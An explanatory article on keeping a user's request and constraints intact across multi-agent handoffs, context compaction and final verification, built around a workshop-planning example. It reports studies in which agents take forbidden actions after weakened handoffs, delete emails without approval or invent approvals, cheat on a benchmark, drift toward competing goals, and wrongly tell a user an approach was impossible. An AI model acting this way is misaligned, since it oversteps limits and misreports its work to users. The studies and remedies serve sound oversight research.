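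The most useful result for an orchestrator is that the merging agent did much better when it had the full description. In 53 tasks, the two agents worked from function names alone, and a third agent combined their incompatible code. When the third agent also had only the function names, its classes passed 52.7 percent of tests. With the full description, they passed 88.9 percent, about the same as the 88.3 percent of a single agent. Adding a report of the conflicts between the two pieces did not improve the score when the merging agent had only the function names, and lowered it to 82.3 percent when it had the full description.

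The agent that merges the results therefore needs the complete original request. The same figures give little reason to divide these tasks, since one agent did equally well without any drafts to merge. The merging agent may simply have rewritten the class.

A better brief gives a subagent more of what the user said, but it can't include decisions that other agents haven't made yet, such as the choice of venue. The orchestrator has to settle these shared decisions before it divides the work, or pass them on as soon as they are made.

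### What each handoff should carry

For the workshop, suppose the orchestrator has run the venue search first and now hands the hotel search to a second subagent. The handoff needs five things:

- **The original request.** The orchestrator copies the user's words in full and labels them as background, so that the subagent doesn't start planning the whole workshop.
- **The assigned requirements.** These are R2 and R6, with their numbers and exact limits: rooms for 12 people, and at most 15 minutes' walk from the venue. The subagent also has to return a full price for R4, which the orchestrator will judge.
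- **The prohibitions.** R7 applies to every agent, so every handoff repeats it.
- **What is done.** The venue costs €2,800, and the handoff gives its address. Nobody has booked it.
- **What is open.** The user has not said whether the group needs one night or two, and the catering has no price yet.

The final item lets the subagent quote both prices. Without it, the subagent might assume one night and report a price that looks final.

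The reply should use the same requirement numbers so that the orchestrator can match each piece of evidence to its requirement. The orchestrator also has to use the reply. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* reports runs in which delegating agents often failed to use the answers they received, and some kept asking a colleague for material that the colleague had already said was unavailable.

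A word-for-word copy of the request keeps details such as "in total" and "don't book anything yet", but it is longer and includes instructions meant for other agents, so the subagent has to work out which ones apply. A paraphrase can be short and specific, but whoever writes it decides what to leave out and how firmly to state the rest. The list above therefore includes both, and the subagent can use the numbered requirements to tell which parts of the user's text are its job.

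### Constraint drift across delegation

Rewording can weaken a rule without removing it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. They define it as what happens when a safety-critical constraint loses its force over actions at some point in a run, even if its words still appear in a prompt or summary. They describe five forms, which arise in memory, delegation, communication, record-keeping and the pursuit of task success. In delegation, the usual problem is that permissions widen as agents pass work on. For example, an agent with permission to inspect some files hands the job to another agent, which takes it as permission to edit them.

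Li and colleagues propose moving such constraints out of the conversation and into signed records, each with a scope, version and expiry date. Software would check the current record before any critical action. They tested a reduced version on 4,979 recorded runs in which agents handled private data. Filtering the final answer left private data in the messages between agents in 68.8 percent of runs, the same share as with no filter. Checking each transfer of information cut that to 3.3 percent. The test covered leaks and record-keeping but not delegation, and because it replayed old runs, it can't show how agents would have reacted to the checks.

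*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* directly observed many delegated subtasks in a set of more than 2,500 runs. When delegating, agents often dropped, narrowed or broadened conditions such as price ceilings, renewal caps and approval requirements. However, those agents worked for different people or organisations, so they had reasons to diverge that the workshop's subagents don't have.

### An experiment on weakened handoffs

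Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind VeriCUA, studied the handoff in isolation in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. Their tasks were invented office requests in which one action was forbidden until someone met a condition. In one, a user wants a summary sent to a vendor before a deadline, but sharing it outside the company requires a security review that hasn't happened.

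Each of the 1,296 trials had three stages. First, a reviewer with the full information identified the obstacle, and the researchers kept only trials in which it was right. A second model call wrote the handoff. A third, the executor, read it and chose an action without seeing the full policy. In the vendor example, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

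The researchers describe an obstacle, which they call a blocker, by four fields. The workshop's ban on bookings fits the same form:

| Field | Meaning | For R7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | The action is forbidden for now | No agent may book |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | Approval of a particular booking |
| Authority | Who can give the go-ahead | The user, and not the orchestrator |
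| Fallback | What the agent may do meanwhile | Note the price and how long the offer lasts |

In the control, the handoff carried this record unchanged. The other experimental conditions covered five ways teamwork can distort a message. The table gives one result for each, plus one for a second form of compression. "Weakened" means the handoff no longer made the action depend on the condition.

| Handoff | What happens to the blocker | Weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
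|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged record | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Compression over several steps | Repeated summaries drop fields or turn a stop into a caveat | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that keeps the fields | The text gets shorter but the structure stays | 27.8% | 0% |
| Convergence | Repeated assurances of low risk drown out the objection | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | An existing plan comes first, and the stop becomes an adjustment to it | 65.3% | 29.2% |
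| Ownership deferral | The next agent inherits the unresolved approval as an optional check | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution | A similar past case stands in for current approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Ownership deferral, in which an agent passes responsibility on to the next one, did the most harm. It led to about twice as many forbidden actions as compression over several steps, although compression damaged more handoffs. An executor may still hesitate when a record is incomplete, but it is more likely to go ahead when the record leaves the approval to its discretion. In the workshop, "check with the user about booking if needed" would be a bad version of R7 because it lets the next agent decide whether to ask.

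These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs go wrong, because the researchers deliberately created the pressures and told the executor to trust the handoff and not let mere caveats stop it. Those instructions made a softened warning especially dangerous. Models also differed widely, since across all conditions GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DS-V4-Pro in its thinking mode did so in 58.3 percent of trials.

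The experiment only indirectly supports copying a user's words over paraphrasing them, because the unchanged record was a structured description of the blocker, not a quotation from a user. The compression results suggest that structure matters more than length. A shorter text that kept the fields produced no forbidden actions, even though it weakened more than a quarter of the blockers.

### Repairing the record or warning the executor

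Sun and colleagues then ran 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through each of two executor set-ups, giving 128 trials per condition. Without repair, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2 percent of trials and chose the forbidden action in 85.2 percent. With all four fields restored, it recognised the blocker in 99.2 percent of trials and never chose the forbidden action.

With only the stop status left out, recognition was 40.6 percent, and 7.0 percent of executors still chose the forbidden action. With any other single field left out, recognition stayed above 90 percent and no executor chose the forbidden action. In a separate test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 percent to zero, while adding only the prerequisite left them at 73.4 percent. For R7, then, "the user has not approved any bookings yet" is a weak warning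 by itself, so the handoff must also include the instruction that no agent may book.

The set-up partly explains this success. Executors that must trust the handoff will obey a clear instruction to stop, and the full repair also replaced the recommended action with a safe one. That replacement can't be the whole explanation, because the version without a fallback kept the old recommendation and still produced no forbidden actions.

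The other remedy changed the executor's instructions and left the damaged handoffs as they were. A mild prompt to check for visible authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, and a strict one cut them to zero. Judged only by the final action, this is almost as good as the repair, but 95.3 percent of the handoffs were still defective, and any later agent that read them without the prompt would face the same risk.

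Suppose the hotel and catering subagents both receive the note that booking approval is "a formality". An authorisation prompt in the hotel subagent's instructions stops it from booking, but the catering subagent has no such prompt and books the caterer. Correcting the note protects both, so the orchestrator should do that first and use the prompt as a second safeguard. The same order applies when an agent shortens its own history during a long run.

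### Handing over half-finished work

A mid-task handoff is harder because some actions have already happened. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model proposes invoice INV-42, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through before a stronger model takes over.

If the second model starts over, it pays the invoice twice. If it sees the payment and reports success, it never sends the receipt. It also must not switch to another invoice, because the user has confirmed this one. Deng and colleagues propose a three-stage method, Commitment-Frontier Residual Completion (CFRC), that finishes the remaining work while preserving what has already been done or confirmed.

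1. **Freeze a contract.** Before the second model proposes anything, the system compares the request with the confirmed choices and the receipts from completed actions. It records the payment as done and the delivery of the receipt file to the verified recipient as open. It also lists which further effects are allowed, and a second payment is not among them. From then on, the second model can't alter this contract.
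2. **Plan everything that remains.** The second model writes its entire plan before it changes anything in the real system. It can rehearse on an isolated copy where one is available. Each step names the obligations it serves and the source of its data. The step that checks delivery, for example, refers to the identification number that the real sending step will return.
3. **Check, then act.** Software compares the whole plan with the contract. If the plan passes, the system carries it out and accepts success only when real receipts show that every open obligation has been met.

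The check in the third stage has a compact form. Let O be the set of open obligations in the contract, H the complete plan, and cov(v) the obligations that step v claims to serve. The coverage of the plan is the union over all its steps:

cov(H) = ⋃ cov(v), for every step v in H

The system admits the plan only if cov(H) = O. In the invoice example, the only obligation in O is to deliver the receipt. A plan to check the account and report success fails because its cov(H) is empty. A plan to send the receipt, verify its delivery and then report success covers the obligation, so the system admits it.

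This expresses the trace link mathematically. If a requirement is in O but not in cov(H), no work is attached to it. If it is in cov(H) but not in O, work is attached to a requirement that the contract doesn't contain.

This is also why the list has to be fixed before anyone proposes a solution. If the second model could write O after making its plan, it could set O equal to cov(H). The condition would then hold for every plan, even one that omits the receipt, so checking it can reveal an omission only if O comes from somewhere other than the plan.

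The condition also works for the workshop. O contains R1 to R6 and R8, but not R7, which limits allowed effects. The venue subtask covers R1, the hotel subtask R2, and the catering subtask R3 and R5. No subtask covers R4, R6 or R8, so the plan fails before any subagent starts. It passes once the orchestrator adds steps to sum the prices, measure the walk and count the pages. This check uses only the requirements listed for each subtask. A plan could pass because the hotel subtask lists R4, even if that subtask never meets it, so CFRC also requires real evidence at the end.

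### Results and limits of CFRC

Deng and colleagues tested CFRC on five benchmarks in which agents use tools to change records. GPT-5.4-mini began each task and GPT-5.5 took over where necessary. The pair averaged 70.8 percent at 34.6 percent of the cost of GPT-5.5 alone, which averaged 69.6 percent. Two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, also averaged 70.8 percent as a pair, at 22.0 percent of the cost of Sol alone, which averaged 70.0 percent. The researchers treat these scores as comparable. The method depends on a competent first model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 began the tasks and Sol finished them, the pair scored 5 points below Sol alone.

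A further experiment separated the stages, each time with GPT-5.5 taking over from the same point:

| What the second model had | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The state reached so far, with no contract | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| A frozen contract, with checks on each step | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| A contract and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| All of CFRC | 70.8% | $38.80 |

A written statement of what remained raised accuracy by about 3 points on its own and cut cost by nearly a third. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from making the second model plan to the end of the task and checking that plan before it acted. The system actively rejected 43 plans, 25 of them for inadequate coverage, and two of the 43 rejections were unnecessary. Every intervention came before the first change to the real system.

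If an action fails after the system has begun to change real records, CFRC stops without undoing the changes already made. A new attempt needs a new contract that starts from the current state. The tests covered one model taking over from another, not several subagents working in parallel.

Deng and colleagues prove that, if the checks and receipts are sound, any continuation CFRC reports as successful satisfies the contract. The more basic limit is that it satisfies the original request only if the contract captured everything the request still required. In an audit, the contracts included 62 of the 68 changes the tasks called for. The six missing changes were implied updates to items not named in the request. Later checks blocked four of those cases, but in the other two the system reported success on unfinished work.

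Freezing a contract can't recover an obligation the orchestrator missed when writing it. If the orchestrator leaves R5 off the list, a plan with no vegetarian meals still satisfies cov(H) = O.

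## Keeping the request intact through long runs

The workshop's orchestrator could write a complete requirement list and careful handoffs and still lose track of the request. Comparing venues, hotels and caterers can take hundreds of steps. By the time the orchestrator has all three prices, the user's message may be far back in the conversation or no longer in it.

Developers call the result "goal loss" or "goal drift", but these names cover different problems. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that goal drift is at least two failures with different repairs. For a divided task, it is useful to separate three:

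| Problem | Example in the workshop | Does restating the request help? |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction has removed the words | The summary mentions the venue, hotel and catering but not the ban on bookings | Yes, because it puts the missing information back |
| The words are present but have little influence | The ban is still in the conversation, 80,000 tokens back, and the agent books anyway | Usually, if the reminder comes close to the decision |
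| The agent has taken up a competing goal | After 60 steps of hunting for discounts, the agent picks the cheapest hotel, a 40-minute walk away | Often not, because the agent may know the limit and still break it |

A developer can usually tell these causes apart by checking what the model received just before its mistake. If the user's words were missing, compaction is the likely cause. If they were there, the developer can rerun the step with a reminder of the request directly before the decision. If the reminder fixes the mistake, the request probably had too little influence the first time; if it doesn't, the model may have been following a competing goal.

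### What compaction removes

A harness usually compacts a conversation once the conversation fills a set share of the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that most popular agents compact by asking a model for a summary, and that Codex warns users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

Codex's summarization instruction, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), already lists constraints and user preferences among the things to include. But a summary has to be short, and *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) points out that exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions are lost first.

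In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often compaction loses what they call side constraints. These are user requirements or preferences that govern how the system carries out a task and still apply to later responses and actions in the session. Removing one leaves the goal of the task intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable. R7, the ban on bookings, is a clear example because an agent that never saw it would still be planning the same workshop.

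The researchers wrote 15 side constraints, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them. They added each one to the first user message of 50 long histories, which gave 750 instances for each compaction condition, and they did this for three kinds of history. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long, and the summaries were typically a few hundred. A model then judged whether each constraint was still in the summary. The table shows the share that survived in five of the eight set-ups:

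| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt from the Pi coding agent | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average over all eight was 17 percent. The GPT-5.4-mini rows come from smaller samples with longer histories, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, the same model and prompt kept nearly every constraint in research sessions and almost none in chats. Pi's prompt has a separate heading for constraints and preferences, but even a good prompt like this doesn't guarantee that they survive.

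Wang and colleagues also tested behaviour with questions that had two possible answers, one of which broke the constraint. After compaction, the model chose the compliant answer about 54 percent of the time, only slightly more often than when the constraint had never been in the history (46 to 51 percent).

Their remedy stores constraints outside the summary. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting constraint into a separate register, which the harness adds after each summary. The register retained 90.3 to 95.1 percent of the constraints, and compliance rose to between 93.4 and 96.3 percent. On the chat histories, telling the summarising model to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention only from 1.3 to 24.8 percent with one model and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent with another, compared with 90.3 percent for the register.

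A register like this can't replace the requirement list. The small model's instructions exclude anything that applies only to the current task, so the model might record the ban on bookings but should skip the €9,000 limit.

### Why benchmarks hide the loss

Losses are smaller in real coding sessions, but concentrated in instructions about how to behave. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examines 269 constraints, taken from 44 sessions, that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept about 81 percent of them. It lost 6.2 percent of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9 percent of process instructions, which describe how to work, and 36.8 percent of scope exclusions, which describe what to leave alone.

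The gap between 81 and 17 percent probably has two causes. First, the 269 constraints include many feature requirements, which Wang and colleagues' side constraints do not. This can't explain the whole gap, because about 63 percent of the scope exclusions also survived. Second, the real sessions came from Claude Code, while most of the models Wang and colleagues tested were open-weight models that run on a single graphics card. When they tested those models on 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6 percent.

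In the workshop, the venue, hotel and catering resemble feature requirements, so a summary will probably keep them. R7 is a scope exclusion, so a summary is much more likely to drop it.

An ordinary benchmark for long tasks would hardly detect the loss of an instruction during compaction. It sets one objective at the start, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent keeps its files. After compaction, the agent can open its own code and see what it was building. But a rule such as "don't use the internet" doesn't appear in those files, and the score depends mainly on the finished product.

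The experiments in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* fit this explanation. Triggering compaction at anywhere from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs, the summaries gradually lost the three rules against cheating, which forbid copying the original program, wrapping it in new code, and using the internet. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Because each summary draws on the previous one, a rule that is dropped stays missing from later summaries.

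Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. The study can't show that missing rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated began cheating before their first compaction.

### When the words are still there

A constraint can lose influence even without compaction. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant answer 59 to 71 percent of the time when it received the full history with the constraint in the first message. When it received a short summary with the constraint directly before the question, it did so 94 to 98 percent of the time on average. The difference reflects both the shorter text and the constraint's position closer to the question.

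For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a constraint at the start of a long tool-use history made almost no difference. Compliance was 45.7 percent with the constraint and 44.5 percent without it. When the constraint came after a summary, compliance was 99.9 percent.

Prohibitions seem to weaken most over long runs. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models follow "do not" rules less reliably as a conversation gets longer, while they keep following "do" rules. The paper's main explanation is that a ban stated at turn 2 has 23 turns of other text competing with it by turn 25. Imitation may also contribute, because an agent that has to end every reply with a summary can copy its earlier replies, but obeying a ban leaves nothing to copy. The experiment could not fully separate the two effects.

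A reminder can restore much of the lost influence. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models doing another task followed formatting instructions 67 to 87 percent of the time. Adding one sentence that reminded them to follow all the formatting instructions raised compliance to between 90 and 100 percent. The study used single prompts, so it can't show how long a reminder lasts in a conversation with hundreds of steps.

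### When the agent has taken up another goal

Later work builds on an experiment in which Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) put language models in charge of a fictional investment fund and gave them a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. In one version, the agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards profit but never told it to change its goal. In another, its instructions were to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions.

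A stronger prompt that told the agent it had only one goal and should ignore the other significantly reduced drift under outside pressure, but it was not enough after the agent had been working on a temporary goal. Of the four models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably returned to its original goal. The others drifted further the longer they had spent on the temporary one. The agents were worse at selling stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

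To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's turns with random strings, drift increased with the number of those turns. These results suggest that agents were imitating the pattern of their earlier behaviour, and that distance from the goal mattered less. The researchers call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. If they are right, a reminder may fail here because it brings the goal closer but leaves the pattern in place.

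Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift at each step by how the agent had divided its money:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

Here B_goal is the amount in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B_other is the amount in stocks that serve the competing goal, and B_total is the whole budget. An agent scores 0 if it puts everything in the right stocks, 0.5 if it splits the budget evenly, and 1 if it puts everything in the wrong stocks.

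Under outside pressure alone, the newer models showed little or no drift over 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

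In a longer takeover test that included a temporary goal, most models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

Menon and colleagues also tested a more explicit prompt that told the agent to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. This consistently eliminated the drift that GPT-5-mini had shown without the instruction. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse. Clearer wording helps when an agent is unsure what the goal requires, but that was not the main problem for most of these models.

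The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. All the models in the study are at least a generation old, so current ones may behave differently.

The takeover result matters for any system in which a cheap model starts the work and a stronger one finishes it. A frozen contract and a list of completed actions might pass on the commitments without the bad example, though Menon and colleagues did not test this. Suppose the orchestrator planning the workshop inherits a plan with a hotel 40 minutes from the venue. Telling it "The limit is 15 minutes" may not be enough, because the hotel is already in the plan. Telling it "Replace the hotel" specifies the action it might otherwise omit.

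### Tests of restatement alone

Few controlled experiments isolate the effect of restating a request, and most of these measure something narrower than whether the final result meets the request.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports the most favourable result. Chen gave agents a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something that would break it. Across seven models, the agents never broke the rule when they had the full history. After compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of episodes. When the harness inserted the rule word for word after the summary, violations fell to zero.

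The inserted rule took up only about 47 tokens, and it didn't make the agents generally reluctant to act. In a separate test on three models, they completed 99 percent of the actions the rules allowed.

Chen also edited summaries by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. The model violated the rule in 60 percent of cases when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen restored it to the same summary. These conditions favoured restatement, because each rule was short and easy to quote, and the agent made a single decision soon after reading it. Chen also kept the summaries very short, so rules may have been lost more often than they would be in practice.

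Wang and colleagues found restatement less effective in a longer run. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest deletions, but not to act until the user approved. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing. After compaction, a scripted user told it to keep going, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. When the user's first message after compaction repeated the constraint, that number fell to 13. Both conditions used the same summaries and mailbox state.

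In some of those 13 sessions, the agent invented an approval or asked for confirmation while it was already deleting. The reminder may have failed in some sessions because the agent had much more work to do after reading it. It may also have failed because a summary can change the task as well as omit a rule. In one reported session, the summary had turned "suggest deletions" into deleting promotional emails and spam, so a restated ban would have conflicted with the wrong goal. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would be.

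Evidence on repeated reminders is mixed. In *Drift No More?* (2025), reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced drift in multi-turn conversations. Drift also levelled off. *ContextEcho* (2026) repeated the opening goal word for word in long coding sessions, either once or every 30 messages, but the effect faded until the sessions resembled those without a reminder. That study measured changes in the model's persona and tone, so it provides little evidence on whether the agents completed their tasks.

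None of these experiments follows several agents through to a merged result. (A coding trial of mid-run reminders comes up with the evidence on final checking.)

### Four remedies, step by step

The remedies work best together, because each one covers a gap in another:

1. Pin the original request. The harness inserts the saved copy word for word after every summary. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a design in which compaction replaces only the agent's working notes and leaves the request as it was. The workshop request would take up fewer than 100 tokens.
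2. Keep the frozen requirement list, with its owners, in a file outside the conversation. Agents add the evidence and update the status of each item as they work.
3. Reread the request and the file after each compaction, before taking any other action. The harness should trigger this step, because an agent that doesn't know something is missing has no reason to look for it. The agent should then open the sources it needs for its next step, such as the caterer's quote.
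4. Restate a requirement just before the decision it governs. For R4 and R6, this means before the orchestrator chooses the combination of venue, hotel and caterer.

Some harnesses already provide a form of pinning. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses don't compact. A compaction method that always kept the oldest turn also preserved the rule. Keeping that turn protects a request made in the first message, but not a later correction.

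Pinning only the first message can do harm if the user has changed their mind. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested an agent in conversations where users revised their requests. The agent scored 0.720 when the user restated the final request at the end and 0.594 when the user did not. The harness therefore has to pin the user's later instructions too.

A file is useful only if the agent reads it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested a method that saved the whole conversation to disk before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Scores did not improve on any of the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on one. This is a weak test of a requirement file, because the scores largely don't reflect whether the agent lost any rules and a requirement file is much shorter than a full history. The result is still a good reason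 to make rereading the file a fixed step.

After compaction, an agent needs more than the user's request. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a real session in which a coding agent had found a way to do exactly what the user wanted, but compaction happened before it had written any of the code. The agent then built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

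Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before that compaction. The agent kept to its approach in all 15 runs without compaction, in 13 of 35 with an ordinary model-written summary, and in 24 of 35 with a method that kept all the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word. The researchers designed that method themselves, and all the runs come from one session, but they registered the comparison in advance and the scorers didn't know which method each run had used.

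Their data also show the limits of rereading. Among runs in which the agent reopened the relevant source code, 86 percent kept to the approach if the agent had already mentioned it again, compared with 44 percent if the agent had not. Agents that read the same lines reached opposite conclusions about whether the approach was possible. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it can't establish that having the plan in mind caused the difference. Still, it would be sensible to record the reasons for decisions in the workshop's file, such as "Hotel B rejected: 25 minutes' walk". Otherwise, an agent that rereads the hotel listings may choose Hotel B because it is cheap.

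For the fourth step, more reminders are not necessarily better. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tested a second model that keeps a memory of the task and decides when to remind the agent of part of it. The agent improved, but neither showing it the entire memory at every step nor reminding it every time explained the improvement. R7 is easy to time because the harness can insert it whenever an agent is about to call a tool that could make a booking.

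## Checking the merged result item by item

After the merge, the orchestrator has a one-page workshop plan, the requirement list and whatever evidence the subagents returned. It could announce that the plan is ready, as it did in the opening example, or it could check the page itself against R1 to R8 and sign off each requirement in turn.

Suppose the user has meanwhile answered the open question about the hotel and wants two nights. The three prices on the page stay the same.

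### The sign-off procedure

Whichever agent does the checking works through eight steps in order:

1. Reopen the original request, with any later messages in which the user changed it. The agent reads the saved text and doesn't rely on memory or a summary. In *RegenHarness* (2026), a harness for robots, a separate verifier rechecks the original completion conditions after every part of the task has passed its own check. The system may report success only if this last check passes too.
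2. Compare the request with the requirement list. Every condition in the request needs an item, and the answer about two nights should have produced a new version of R2.
3. Inspect the merged result as it now stands. That means opening the final file, because an earlier draft or a subagent's report may no longer match it. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, requires the itinerary an agent sends to a traveller to match the final bookings.
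4. Name the evidence that would prove each item before looking for it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) fixes its list of claims before any check runs, so that the evidence can't change what the system is evaluating.
5. Record met, not met or unknown for each item, with the evidence beside it. A single verdict on the whole can hide a neglected item. The security firm behind Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) repeatedly asked Codex for bugs and high test coverage in the same run, and Codex did one of them far better than the other.
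6. Repair only what failed. Each failed item becomes a new, narrow subtask. Zhang (2026), in *ScopeAct*, describes a phone agent that works this way: a final review compares the state of the phone with the original instruction, and unmet requirements become new subgoals.
7. Recheck every item the repair could have broken. The trace links show which items these are.
8. Report what remains open. *HTN-Orchestrate* keeps "completed" separate from "resolved", because a subtask can finish without settling its question. If the budget runs out first, the system lists the unresolved requirements with its answer.

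### What counts as evidence

Agents produce a lot of text that looks like evidence, such as the hotel subagent's message that its choice is "within budget". In VeriCUA, Sun and colleagues therefore label each piece of evidence as attested or asserted. Attested evidence is an observation of the actual state of the task, while asserted evidence is a record of what the agent intended or claimed, including its completion message. The checker can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can't mark a requirement met on that evidence alone.

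*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) applies the same principle to earlier reviews, instructing its judge to verify the underlying fact even if somebody has already signed off on the work. In the workshop example, the orchestrator uses the venue subagent's verdict that R1 is met to find which quote to open, and relies on the quote as evidence.

The evidence the checker needs depends on the requirement. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* records, for each condition, whether the log of the agent's actions is enough or the checker must examine the delivered result. For R8, the checker needs the final file, because the log might show a one-page draft that a later edit made longer. For R7, the checker needs the log, because the ban on bookings covers the whole run. *AGIBenchmark* also counts a forbidden action as a violation even if the agent later repairs it.

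### Signing off the workshop plan

In the first check, six requirements are met, one is not met and one is unknown. The table shows these verdicts and those after the orchestrator replaces the hotel.

| No. | Evidence at the first check | First verdict | Evidence after the repair | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Venue | Quote: holds 12, free on both days | Met | Same quote, since the venue hasn't changed | Met |
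| R2 Hotel | Offer: rooms for 12, two nights | Met | New hotel's offer: rooms for 12, two nights | Met |
| R3 Catering | Quote: 12 people, both days | Met | Same quote, since the caterer hasn't changed | Met |
| R4 Under €9,000 | 2,800 + 4,600 + 1,900 = 9,300 | Not met | 2,800 + 4,200 + 1,900 = 8,900 | Met |
| R5 Vegetarian meals | Quote doesn't mention them | Unknown | Caterer's written reply: two included, same price | Met |
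| R6 Walk of 15 minutes at most | Route from the old hotel: 9 minutes | Met | Route from the new hotel: 13 minutes | Met |
| R7 No bookings | Action logs of all agents, plus messages sent | Met | The same records, extended to cover the repair | Met |
| R8 One page | Page count of the file: 1 | Met | Page count of the new file: 1 | Met |

The plan costs €9,300 and the user asked for a total under €9,000, so the hotel must cost less than €4,300. The cheapest hotel on file is Hotel B at €4,000, but the hotel subagent had rejected it because of its 25-minute walk. Choosing it would meet R4 but violate R6, so the orchestrator picks a third hotel at €4,200.

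The old verdict on R6 no longer holds once the hotel changes, because the nine-minute walk was from the previous hotel. The verdict on R2 no longer holds for the same reason. The orchestrator also rechecks R7, because the hotel subagent has run again, and R8, because a longer address could push the text onto a second page. *RegenHarness* enforces a similar rule in software by tying each package of evidence to a version of the robot's state and rejecting packages from an obsolete version.

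R5 needed more evidence but no repair. The orchestrator sent the catering subagent back to the caterer, who confirmed the meals at the quoted price. If the caterer had asked for another €120, the total would have risen to €9,020 and R4 would have failed again. New evidence can therefore make a recheck necessary even when the plan has not changed.

All eight items are now met. In keeping with the user's wishes, nobody has reserved the rooms, so the orchestrator should report that the price and availability are confirmed only as of the time of the check. If the caterer hadn't replied, the orchestrator would also need to report that the plan meets seven requirements and that the vegetarian meals are unconfirmed.

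### Why the repair should stay small

The orchestrator could have discarded the plan and restarted with a lower budget for each subagent, but it would have lost the evidence for the venue and the caterer, which had no problems.

*Verify Before You Commit* (2026), which corrects faults in an agent's reasoning before the agent acts on it, states the preference for small repairs as a formula:

r* = argmin over r of [V(r) + λ · Δ(r, r₀)]

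Here r₀ is the original version, r is a possible replacement, V(r) is the number of acceptance criteria that r fails, Δ(r, r₀) measures how much r differs from the original, and λ is the weight given to that difference. Replacing one hotel and replacing all three suppliers might both satisfy the criteria, but the second has a much larger Δ. Since one correction can expose further faults, the method repeats the audit and repair until an audit finds no faults.

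In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of revising travel plans after a disruption, such as a hotel becoming unavailable. When there was only one disruption, a program that repaired the existing plan nearly matched the overall success of a rival set-up. When the repair succeeded, it kept substantially more of the itinerary the traveller had accepted.

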